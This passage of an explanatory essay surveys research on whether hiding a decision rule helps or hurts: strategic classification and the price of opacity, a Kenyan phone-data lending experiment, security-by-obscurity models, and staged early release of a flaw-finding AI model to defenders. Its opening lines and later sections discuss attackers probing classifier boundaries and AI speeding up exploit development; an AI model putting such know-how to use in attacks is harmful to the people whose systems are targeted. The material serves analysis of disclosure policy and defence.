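In a separate test, attackers that knew the boundary always succeeded within 50 attempts when the filter declined to decide on a random 30% of queries. They never succeeded when it declined to decide on queries in a band around the boundary, but that band was wide enough to cover about 90% of the available inputs.

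## When does keeping a decision rule secret backfire?

Most people who try to work out how a bank makes lending decisions are applicants rather than attackers, and some of them deserve a loan. If the bank hides its rule, a good applicant may fail to do what the rule requires, and the bank then turns away a good customer. Secrecy can therefore hurt the bank, whereas it could never hurt the defender in the zero-sum games on image classifiers.

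### People who want a favourable decision

Strategic classification, the field in which Geary and Gouk tested randomised rules, studies applicants who change their own features to get in. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its usual form. It opens with the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their home, which predicts success well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

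In one model, a firm publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so someone the rule would reject will make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted if that cost is under 2. The firm wants its decisions to match h(x), which is whether the person was qualified before changing anything, because a change such as buying books can get a child accepted without making them a better pupil.

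This is a Stackelberg game in which the firm leads. It resembles the spam-filter games, where honest senders and the filter both want legitimate email to arrive. Hardt and colleagues thought zero-sum models fit poorly because both sides often gain from the same decision, as when a good college admits a good student.

As with attackers, the firm has to predict people's best reply to its rule, so it needs to know how hard it is for them to make changes, and it can still gain by committing to a rule first. But confusing the other side no longer has a predictable effect. Confusion weakens an attacker's attacks, but among applicants it can help the firm, if an unqualified person gives up, or hurt it, if a qualified person falls short.

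### When applicants have to guess

Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from past decisions. In Germany, for example, campaigners collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that keeps its rule f secret. Applicants see some earlier cases and decisions, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and change their features to satisfy f̂. The firm doesn't know f̂. It uses a rule built for applicants who know f exactly, and hopes that applicants with a good estimate will behave in much the same way.

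Let Δ_f̂(x) be the features that a person with original features x presents after responding to f̂. The firm's error is then

err(f, f̂) = P(h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))),

and the price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

The effect of secrecy on a firm's decision rule can be measured as the rule's error when it is secret minus its error when everyone knows it. If the difference is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

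A one-dimensional example shows how a tiny misunderstanding of the rule can greatly increase the firm's errors. Suppose applicants' scores follow a standard bell curve around 0, and anyone with a score of 0 or more is qualified. Raising a score costs 1 per point, and nobody will raise theirs by 2 points or more. The firm should then require a score of 2. If applicants know this, everyone who starts above 0 gets in, raising their score to 2 if necessary. Nobody who starts below 0 finds it worthwhile to do so, and the firm makes no mistakes.

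Now suppose the firm hides the threshold and all applicants share a slightly wrong estimate of it.

| Estimated threshold | People whom the true and estimated rules classify differently, before any changes | Qualified people rejected, as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **2.0 (correct)** | 0% | 0% |
| **1.9** | 0.6% | 47.7% |
| **2.1** | 0.5% | 4.0% |

If applicants believe the threshold is 1.9 when it is actually 2, qualified applicants below 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9, and the firm rejects them all. The two thresholds give different results only for scores between 1.9 and 2, and few applicants start in that range, but the mistaken belief moves them into it. If applicants instead believe the threshold is 2.1, most of the qualified ones raise their scores slightly more than they need to and are accepted. Only those who start between 0 and 0.1 give up, because they think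 acceptance is out of reach.

The large error in the middle row occurs only if applicants trust their estimate completely. If the same applicants aimed for 2.05 to be safe, only those between 0 and 0.05 would give up, and the error would be 2%. People who know they are guessing would probably leave some margin, so the price of opacity is likely to be large mainly when applicants are overconfident.

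### Which way the price goes

Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret can change a decision only from acceptance to rejection. This is because people who know the rule always satisfy it whenever doing so is worthwhile for them.

Call this group E. It contains qualified people, whose rejection is a new mistake, and unqualified people, whose rejection corrects an old one. The price of opacity is the share of the first kind minus the share of the second. The second share can't exceed err(f, f), because the firm was already making those mistakes when the rule was public. The price must therefore be positive if

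P(E) > 2 err(f, f).

In the paper, the right-hand side is 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁, where f\* is the best available rule for informed applicants and ε₁ is the extra error of the rule the firm learned. The two expressions are equal. A firm is therefore most likely to lose by hiding its rule when that rule is very accurate for informed applicants.

The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduces errors. Suppose the firm in the example naively sets its threshold at 0. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between −2 and 0 moves up to 0 and is accepted, so 47.7% of its decisions are wrong. If it hides the threshold and applicants believe it is −0.1, the unqualified ones stop just short of 0 and the firm makes no mistakes, so the price is −47.7 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues found a less extreme case in a simulation with two overlapping bell curves, where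 the price stayed negative however many decisions the applicants had seen.

Secrecy backfires when a firm has raised its requirements to account for manipulation. Qualified people then have to change their features to be accepted, and they can't do so reliably without knowing the rule. A firm whose rule accepts qualified people as they are runs much less risk by hiding it.

### Simulated loan applicants

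In tests on a single bell curve like the one above, Ghalme and colleagues gave each applicant a separate sample of between 4 and 4,096 past decisions. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points with the smallest samples and levelled off at about 30 points with samples of around 100 decisions, although applicants could already estimate the rule closely from about 30 decisions. In a related test with a fixed ideal threshold, the price of opacity was about 35 points in roughly half of the runs and zero in the others. This split is what one would expect if underestimating the threshold is very harmful and overestimating it is nearly harmless.

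They then used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform, with six features that applicants could plausibly change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries. An ordinary linear rule was 84% accurate when nobody changed anything. The rule of Hardt and colleagues was nearly as accurate when applicants knew the rule. When applicants had to learn it from a few examples, accuracy fell by about 9 points, and even with 4,096 examples it was about 4 points lower. With 1,024 examples, most applicants changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary.

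The applications are real, but the applicants' responses are simulated, and the "correct" decisions are based on the platform's own risk scores rather than on who repaid. The figures show what would happen if applicants trusted their estimates, but the data can't confirm that they would.

Secrecy also affected applicants unequally. With few examples, about half of the qualified people whom the public rule would have accepted were rejected. Because Prosper had a social network, Ghalme and colleagues could also simulate what each person would infer from friends and friends of friends. One applicant qualified without any changes, but nearly all of their contacts had been refused, so the applicant misjudged the rule, changed features that were fine, and lost the loan. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) analyses such gaps between groups when people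 see a noisy version of the rule. If people combine that signal sensibly with their prior beliefs, the gaps depend on both the noise and those beliefs.

### A price of transparency

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measured the opposite effect five years earlier. In its model, a person knows a true value X but wants the designer of an algorithm to believe it is X + Θ, where Θ is a bias. One of the paper's examples is a professor writing a reference for a favourite student, where X is the student's ability. The designer sorts the reports into k categories, and the designer's loss is the average squared distance between X and the value assigned to the report's category.

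The price of transparency is the designer's cost when the algorithm is public, divided by its cost when the algorithm is hidden. In this model, people are assumed to report X truthfully if the algorithm is hidden. If it is public, they first commit to a way of slanting their reports, and the designer, knowing this, then chooses the best classifier. People are therefore the Stackelberg leader, unlike in the game of Hardt and colleagues.

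At equilibrium, people report X + αΘ, where X is the truth and Θ is their bias. If the two are unrelated, α is between 0 and 1, and if they also have equal variance, α is about 0.62. In that case, the error is about 1.5 times what it would be under honest reporting with two categories, and 3.1 times with four. The ratios differ mostly because four categories describe X much more accurately when people are honest, so a similar amount of added error is a larger multiple of the honest error. As a share of the variance of X, the added error is 0.18 with two categories and 0.24 with four.

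This price is never below 1, because a slanted report never serves the designer better than a truthful one. The model can help estimate how much strategic reporting harms the designer, but it can't show that secrecy backfires, because it rules out the guessing that makes secrecy harmful.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested disclosure on people who had money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners around Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to set credit limits. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them.

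Each week, participants who opted in received a "challenge". In some weeks the challenge had no incentive, which showed how people normally behaved. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. From the responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming.

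In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (roughly 10 dollars) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the trait, the kind of rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see the rule got the weight on each behaviour and a calculator for trying out changes. The others knew only the trait and the reward.

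The standard rule was fitted with LASSO, a common regression method that keeps only a few predictors. The alternative, a robust rule, assumed that people would change each behaviour by an amount equal to the payment per action divided by a cost parameter, and it used the weights that predict best after those changes. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. At the estimated cost parameters, this would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, so the robust rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents. It hardly changed the reward for outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

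The table gives the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) in dollars, pooled over income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard rule** | 4.00 | 4.93 | 23% |
| **Rule built to expect manipulation** | 3.80 | 4.31 | 13% |

Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosure raises error by 23% with the standard rule and by at most about 8% with the robust one. They reason that a firm able to keep its rule secret would use the standard one, so the 8% compares the error of the hidden standard rule (4.00) with that of the disclosed robust rule (4.31). But the robust rule had the lower error even when both were hidden, perhaps because its smaller weights made it less sensitive to noise. Disclosure would raise the error of a firm already using the robust rule by 13%, so 8% is not a safe upper limit.

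The estimates are also rough, because each figure in the table rests on between 216 and 252 person-weeks. For income alone, the error was lower when people were paid under a hidden rule (3.24) than in weeks without incentives (3.55), so chance could account for differences of a few tenths of a dollar. The phone data also predicted income and intelligence very poorly even without incentives.

People who couldn't see the income rule seem to have guessed wrong. They made fewer calls and sent more texts, while the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. People who could see the rule changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. None of these changes was clearly distinguishable from zero, but they are consistent with the idea that applicants who can't see a rule put effort into the wrong behavior.

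### Why the three measures disagree

The three measures compare different things, so the price of opacity can suggest that hiding a rule is harmful while the other two suggest that revealing it is.

| Measure | What people do when the rule is hidden | Does the rule change on disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| **Price of opacity** | Respond to an estimate from past decisions | No, it is robust in both cases |
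| **Price of transparency** | Report truthfully | Yes, the designer adapts it to slanted reports |
| **Kenya, 23%** | Guess from the trait and the reward | No, it is standard in both cases |
| **Kenya, 8%** | Guess from the trait and the reward | Yes, from standard to robust |

Whether secrecy backfires depends on the rule. Ghalme and colleagues start with a rule that works only if qualified people know what to do, so secrecy hurts it. Disclosure hurts the standard rule in Kenya because that rule works best when nobody changes their behaviour. Unlike qualified loan applicants trying to meet a threshold, rich participants in Kenya did not have to do anything for the rule to classify them correctly.

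None of the measures is the Stackelberg payoff minus the Nash payoff, because none has a hidden case in which both sides correctly anticipate each other. A firm deciding whether to publish its rule should compare the best rule it could use in secret with the best one it could use in public, given what people would realistically guess. The Kenyan experiment comes closest to this comparison. Its better hidden rule had an error of 3.80 and its better disclosed rule had an error of 4.31, so on that comparison disclosure increased the error.

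### The slower side leads

A firm can also keep its rule secret and retrain it as people learn to manipulate it, which Björkegren and colleagues call the industry approach. In one of their simulations, chosen to show how badly this can go, a standard rule had a squared error of 3,961 once people responded to it. Retraining on all the data so far cut the error to 626 after one round, 8.4 after two and 1.96 after a thousand. The robust rule achieved 1.94 immediately. When the firm retrained only on the latest round, the rule swung back and forth without settling.

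If retraining settles, it ends at a rule that is the best reply to the behaviour it causes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that change the data they are meant to predict, calls such a rule performatively stable. A performatively optimal rule has the lowest error after people have responded, so its error is never higher than a stable rule's. The firm finds the optimal rule by anticipating how people will respond, as a Stackelberg leader does.

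Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates more slowly leads. Suppose a provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their methods once a week. A spammer gains little by adapting to a filter that will soon be replaced, and should instead choose the messages that will do best after the filter has adapted to them. The spammers therefore lead. If the filter stays in place for months, it leads instead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that simple learning methods converge to the equilibrium led by the slower side if the speeds differ enough and some regularity conditions hold. As an example of people leading an algorithm, they cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares and then came back.

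Both sides can do better when the users lead. In a simple version of one of the paper's examples, a firm predicts an outcome from one feature. In honest data, the feature has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and each extra point of the feature goes with one extra point of the outcome. The firm gives the feature a weight θ, and users can all inflate the feature by the same amount μ, up to 2 points. Users gain μθ, and the firm's avoidable loss is ½[(1 − θ)² + (μθ)²].

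| | Firm leads | Users lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflation μ** | 2 | 1 |
| **Weight θ** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Users' gain** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Firm's loss** | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If the firm leads, users inflate the feature as much as they can whatever its weight, so the firm gives it little weight. If users lead, they know that the firm will respond to inflation μ by lowering the feature's weight to θ = 1/(1 + μ²). Their gain, μ/(1 + μ²), is highest at μ = 1, so they limit their inflation to that level and the firm can rely more on the feature.

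This restraint requires users to act as a group. One person who inflated by 2 while everyone else stayed at 1 would gain 1 instead of 0.5, without noticeably affecting the weight. If everyone did the same, they would get the result in the left-hand column again. Drivers who coordinate may manage to hold back, but thousands of competing spammers probably would not.

The example also leaves out a constant term from the firm's formula. With one, the firm could subtract an inflation that is the same for everyone and lose nothing. A second result from Zrnic and colleagues is more convincing because only unqualified people manipulate their features, so the firm can't make this correction. For logistic regression, they prove that neither side is worse off when the users lead. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better when users led if users could change their features a lot and at least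 half of them were unqualified. Otherwise, it often made no difference who led.

If a firm retrains its model quickly, users can learn little about its future weights from the ones it publishes today. Users who want to plan ahead need to know how the firm retrains.

### Responding to last year's rule

Frequent rule changes cause more trouble if people respond to rules that the firm has already replaced. For example, university applicants may know last year's cutoff but not this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a firm that is still learning a good rule as people arrive one at a time. If the firm hides its current rule, people respond to a weighted average of the old ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it.

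Hiding the decision rule can provably multiply the number of mistakes, up to a constant factor, by 1/(1 − γ) or by k. Here γ is higher when people take longer to forget rules that no longer apply, and k is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The factor k arises because secrecy also hides information from the firm. When people know the rule, those who can't satisfy it have no reason to change anything, so a rejected person shows their true features. When the rule is hidden, people may change their features and still be rejected, and the firm can't tell which of up to k starting points they started from.

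These worst-case results apply to firms that choose their rules without randomising, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly. A firm that already knew that rule and kept using it would make no mistakes, with or without secrecy. All the extra mistakes from secrecy therefore occur while the firm is learning, which is also when it might most want to keep its rule secret.

### Revealing part of the rule

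A firm can also truthfully reveal only part of its rule. Suppose an employer will test candidates on one of four topics, and nobody passes without studying that topic. Passing adds 1 to a candidate's payoff. Each topic studied subtracts 0.3 from a qualified candidate's payoff and 0.6 from an unqualified candidate's.

| Topics the employer says it may test | Cost of studying them all, qualified | Cost of studying them all, unqualified | Who passes |
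|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the real one** | 0.3 | 0.6 | Everyone |
| **The real one and one other** | 0.6 | 1.2 | Qualified candidates |
| **All four** | 1.2 | 2.4 | Nobody |

Naming two topics is the best policy because it leaves just enough uncertainty to deter unqualified candidates. This holds whether candidates insist on being certain to pass or weigh the odds, with each topic equally likely.

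Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, analyse people who act on how likely they think each possible rule is. The firm has a fixed rule and names a set of possible rules that must include the real one. People rule out everything outside the set and respond based on how likely they consider each remaining rule. Full disclosure means naming only the real rule, so the best set is never worse for the firm than full disclosure, and it can be strictly better. Finding that set is NP-hard if people's initial beliefs can take any form, but tractable if each person has a single qualification score and people initially consider all the rules equally likely.

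Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious people, who change their features only if every rule in the published set would then accept them. The firm learns its real rule and the set together, within limits that a regulator imposes. In a test on artificial data, the boundary between qualified and unqualified people had corners, while each rule could draw only a straight line. The accuracies after people responded were:

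| What the firm does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Ignores manipulation** | 62.9% |
| **Expects manipulation and publishes its rule** | 88.4% |
| **Publishes two possible rules** | 94.5% |
| **Publishes three possible rules** | 99.2% |

The extra rules discourage people, but they also change the shape of the region people must reach. Someone has to satisfy all three lines at once, so that region has corners even though the real rule is a single line. People sort themselves by whether they can reach it. The firm can then do better than any straight-line rule would if nobody changed anything. The data were designed to have a suitable shape, so the result shows that such a gain is possible, but not how much a typical lender would gain.

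If the firm publishes the weights but gives only a range for the threshold, it can't achieve better accuracy than with full disclosure, although the vagueness can still discourage some manipulation. For a fixed real rule, adding more possible rules can increase but never reduce the effort qualified people need to be sure of acceptance. In the artificial test, though, the set of three possible rules harmed qualified people less than the single published rule did, because the single rule had to be strict to keep unqualified people out.

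Both approaches assume that people use only the information in the published set. A candidate might instead try to infer which of the rules the firm would prefer to use, just as the attacker inferred that the police station was hiding a patrol. People also talk to earlier candidates. If the employer tests the same topic every year, the second topic on its list will soon stop deterring anyone, and well-connected candidates will find out first. Choosing the topic at random each time would prevent this, as long as the employer is equally happy to test either one.

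## Does outside scrutiny change the answer?

Game models with only a defender and an attacker leave out the people who look for flaws so that someone can fix them. A company that hides how its system works hinders these people as well as attackers. Computer-security experts have long argued that secrecy therefore does more harm than good, and a 2026 model gives conditions under which they are right.

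### What Kerckhoffs's principle says

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same point more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key, which is easy to change, has to stay secret.

This advises engineers to design a system as if the enemy will learn how it works. It does not claim that publishing a system makes it safer or that hiding it is useless. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding the workings of a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection and argue that secrecy weakens systems indirectly, because fewer people test them.

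A defender that publishes the probability of running each model but hides which one it draws follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the draw as its key. But a 128-bit cipher key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, while a draw between two models has only two, so an attacker can guess it correctly at least half the time. A defender that always runs the same model has no separate key. The model's parameters are both the design and the secret, so an attacker who gets them needs nothing else.

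### Honest and malicious searchers

The case for openness therefore depends mostly on what outsiders do with the information. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this as a contest between people searching for flaws. The first person to find a flaw reports it if they are honest, and exploits or sells it if they are malicious. Each searcher picks one system to examine without seeing what the others pick.

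Examining an open system is free. Examining a closed one costs k, which can include the effort of working out how it operates and the risk that its owner will sue. If n people examine the same system, searcher i finds a flaw first with probability

w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)),

where s is a searcher's skill and the weight w rises with skill. Someone who searches alone always succeeds.

Suppose that finding a flaw first is worth V to a searcher, whose chance of doing so is P_C in the closed system and P_O in the open one. The searcher then prefers the closed system if

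V(P_C − P_O) > k.

The closed system attracts people only if it is less crowded, so that P_C is higher than P_O. That better chance is worth more to someone with a larger reward, while the cost is the same for everyone. Park and Park assume that malicious searchers have larger rewards, because a flaw can sell for far more than a company pays for a report. At any given skill level, malicious searchers are therefore more willing than honest ones to examine the closed system.

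Their simplest result covers two searchers, one open system and one closed system. If the malicious reward is at least 2k, the winner of the closed system is more likely to be malicious than the winner of the open system. The condition ensures that someone searches the closed system. If both searchers always chose the open one, the less skilled would win less than half the time and, if malicious, would gain by searching the closed system alone, even after subtracting k.

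### A case with two searchers

An invented example shows that the words "that someone has won" matter. Suppose two equally skilled searchers are each malicious with probability 20%, and finding a flaw first is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 3 to an honest one. If the other searcher examines the closed system with probability c and the open system otherwise, a searcher's chance of winning is 1 − c/2 in the closed system and (1 + c)/2 in the open one. The difference is ½ − c, so a malicious searcher prefers the closed system when 10(½ − c) > k.

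The table shows the equilibrium in which both searchers follow the same strategy. Honest searchers always choose the open system at these costs.

| Cost of examining the closed system | Malicious searchers who choose it | Closed system exploited | Open system exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 36% | 0% |
| **4** | 50% | 19% | 11% |
| **4.8** | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| **6** | 0% | 0% | 20% |

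The two-searcher result applies to the first three rows, where only a malicious searcher can win in the closed system. In the third row, however, attackers exploit the closed system 4% of the time and the open one 18%, because hardly anyone examines the closed system. An owner who wants to avoid attacks would choose secrecy whenever the cost is above about 4.3.

### What a crowd changes

With many searchers, someone is almost certain to examine the closed system too. Park and Park's main theorem covers any finite number of open and closed systems and a random number of searchers. Searchers differ in how much they value a find. For any given level of reward, a larger share of malicious searchers than of honest ones values a find above that level.

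Malicious searchers win a larger share of the total value won in closed systems than in open ones, whatever the average number of searchers, provided that someone examines a closed system. Every open system is also more likely than every closed one to have an honest winner, and less likely to have a malicious one, if two conditions hold. There must be enough searchers, and above some reward level, the fraction of honest searchers with such rewards must be smaller than the fraction of malicious searchers by at least a fixed proportion.

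The number of searchers needed depends on how much the rewards of honest and malicious searchers differ. Park and Park calculate upper bounds on this number for one open and one closed system, with 20% of searchers malicious. If honest searchers' average reward is half that of malicious ones, between 6 and 28 searchers are enough in the settings they try. If 90% of honest searchers have rewards from the same distribution as malicious ones, the bound can be as high as 4,303.

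The table below applies their model to one of these settings, in which a find is worth 2 on average to a malicious searcher and 1 to an honest one, and examining the closed system costs 1. To keep the calculation simple, it assumes all searchers are equally skilled. The last column differs only in assuming that examining the open system costs everyone 0.1, which leaves the closed system's figures unchanged to the nearest point.

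| Average number of searchers | Closed system exploited | Open system exploited, if free to examine | Open system exploited, if examining it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| **20** | 43% | 17% | 21% |
| **1,000** | 89% | 20% | 59% |

The closed system is slightly safer with an average of two searchers, but the open system is much safer with 20. The number of searchers may therefore determine whether a little-known product is safer open or closed, since few people will examine it even if its owner publishes everything.

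The last column shows why free access matters. With 1,000 searchers and no cost, about 993 examine the open system, and each has roughly one chance in a thousand of being first. At a cost of 0.1, that chance is too small to make searching worthwhile for most people, and only about 39 still do it. They have unusually large rewards, so most of them are malicious.

Park and Park acknowledge that their general result may fail if examining an open system takes everyone even a little effort. As the number of potential searchers grows, only people with ever larger rewards take part, and the mix of honest and malicious searchers approaches the same limit in open and closed systems. Park and Park still expect open systems to be safer for realistic numbers of searchers, as in the table. The result also holds if some honest searchers, however few, need no effort, as when people find flaws by accident.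 But most searchers need skill and time to read unfamiliar code.

### When a report does not lead to a fix

In this model, an honest discovery protects the system. The model does not cover what happens after the discovery, but Park and Park describe a growing backlog of flaws that AI tools have helped to find and human developers have not yet fixed. They argue that the backlog would strengthen their result, because honest people gain less from reporting flaws that nobody repairs.

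The backlog also weakens the case for openness, because an honest report helps only if the flaw is repaired. With an average of 20 searchers and free access to the open system, an honest searcher finds the flaw first 83% of the time in the open system and 44% of the time in the closed one. If every unrepaired flaw eventually led to an attack, the open system would be safer only if more than about a third of reports led to a repair.

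Adversarial examples are a hard case. A software patch can remove a flaw for everyone who installs it, but teaching a classifier to label one altered picture correctly leaves countless others that fool it. Adversarial training fixes many at once, but never all. The model of a race between honest researchers and attackers to find a flaw first doesn't fit well either, because a researcher who finds one such picture doesn't stop an attacker from finding another.

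Scrutiny has helped classifiers in a different way. Tramèr and colleagues could break thirteen defences because the defences were public, and anyone choosing a defence now knows not to rely on them. This benefit requires publishing methods in enough detail to test. Announcing only that a model is defended gives outside testers very little to work with, and it raised the error of image classifiers by about one percentage point at most.

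### Pavlovic's case for obscurity

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, objects to Kerckhoffs's principle because it lets attackers study the defender while the defender learns nothing about them. He distinguishes a player's type, such as its preferences and methods, from its secrets. For a house, the lock is the type and the key is the secret. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game in which types are public and only secrets are hidden. Pavlovic thinks types are hidden too, and that a defender improves its odds by studying the attacker's type and obscuring its own.

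He illustrates this with a toy game in which an attacker and a defender have equal forces and borders of equal length. Each player can see the other's next move anywhere on a straight line between two points the player controls. A defender that keeps its territory round encloses the most land but sees nothing beyond its own border, so an attacker that surrounds it can always strike the weakest spot. If the defender lets the attacker push a dent into the border, it can see the attacker's next moves inside the dent. By giving up some land as bait, the defender can learn how the attacker behaves and eventually contain it.

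Pavlovic admits that this works only if the defender has land to spare and the attacker keeps taking the bait. The game also supports watching attackers more than hiding from them, since the defender gains only from what it sees. The police station that hid a patrol unit is a stronger example of a defender gaining by concealing its type, and the attacker in that example reasoned correctly about what might be hidden.

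Pavlovic's other idea is a system whose code anyone can read but for which an attack is very hard to devise. As an extreme case, he imagines a system that could be broken only by an attack that also yields a proof that P ≠ NP, which would settle a famous open problem in computer science. The attack might be easy to run once someone had found it. He presents this as a direction for research and concedes that hiding a program's workings usually fails because reverse engineering is easy. Protection that relies on attacks being hard to devise also weakens as AI systems get better at finding them.

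### Swire's conditions

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why computer scientists say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". In his model, whether a disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
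|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The argument for open source depends on the assumptions that attackers learn little new from disclosure, and that disclosure improves the design of defences and spreads good ones to other people who need them. Secrecy becomes more attractive when any of these assumptions fails. An army can tell its own units about a weakness and order them to deal with it, so it gains little by making the weakness public. A maker of mass-market software can't tell all its users about a weakness without also telling attackers.

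Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. Attackers can probe firewalls, encryption algorithms and mass-market software repeatedly with little effort, and they learn more each time. On a security mailing list, a critic argued that attackers can run any program as often as they need. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, quotes Swire's reply that this isn't true when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. Swire's reply applies to a classifier behind a strict query limit, but not to one that people can download.

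How much attackers learn from each attempt also matters. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out a variable for this in an early draft of Swire's article and notes that secrecy helps surveillance a great deal. Someone under surveillance may see no sign of it. Similarly, a fraudster learns less from a bank that quietly sends suspicious payments for later review than from one that refuses them at once.

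There is some direct evidence that disclosure can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and to more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This is a reason to tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. It doesn't contradict Park and Park, whose argument is about who finds a flaw first.

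Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the developer, then publish it after a delay, typically 90 days, that allows time for a fix. This practice is called coordinated disclosure.

### Secrecy about AI models

Hall and colleagues think AI developers should learn from this history. Software companies once threatened people who reported flaws, but many now pay them. AI companies' terms of service often forbid or discourage the tests that would find flaws, and some researchers have had to redact their findings. Hall and colleagues recommend clear procedures for reporting flaws, protection for those who report them, and precise statements of which threats a system does not guard against.

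They also reject two common arguments for secrecy. Software companies warned that openness would expose trade secrets and stop innovation, but greater openness does not appear to have crippled the industry. Others worry that criminals will misuse what developers publish, and they reply that criminals also misuse encrypted messaging, which protects journalists and dissidents too. They accept that the balance depends on the case.

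Hall and colleagues name several limits to the comparison with software. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so a full description of the model can expose people who had no part in building it. It may also be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model repeats private records from its training data, the developer, the owner of the data and the people in it may want different things. Hall and colleagues also mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in AI and biosecurity are hard to fix.

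Another difference is that people can game a measure once they know a system uses it, as the parents did when they filled an attic with unread books. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where a well-designed cipher works as well after publication as before. But hiding the measure can mislead honest people, as the price of opacity shows.

Their paper argues from experience and analogy about transparency in general, not about defending models against attack. It makes a good case for letting outsiders test AI systems, but is much less informative about whether a particular disclosure would help attackers more than defenders.

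### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also choose who gets access first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study an AI company whose new model is good at finding software flaws, which helps both the defenders who repair software and the attackers who target it. As the Stackelberg leader, the company can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders W weeks before the public. Defenders and attackers then play a zero-sum game over 48 weeks.

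To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to find it and build an attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each step other than shipping succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the AI model in use, and a step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. For a single flaw, the estimated probabilities give these average times:

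| Who has which model | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Both have GPT-4o** | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| **Both have Claude Opus 4.6** | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| **Both have Claude Mythos Preview** | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| **Only the defender has Mythos Preview; the attacker has Opus 4.6** | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

These times leave out a shortcut for attackers, who can compare a patched program with the old version to see what the patch repaired. They still show why giving both sides a better model may not help the defender. Both sides get faster, but the attacker gains more, and users take just as long to install a patch. In the full game with two flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's losses.

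The company's best choice for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is to give defenders the new model 24 weeks early. Compared with immediate public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's losses by about a quarter. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

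The best length for the head start is much less certain than the case for giving one. Landolt and colleagues had to assume how much is lost with each week of delay, and with one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The weekly probabilities are estimates from a panel of five experts, all simulated by the language model GPT-5.1. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates within the panel's range of disagreement, early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials for each new model.

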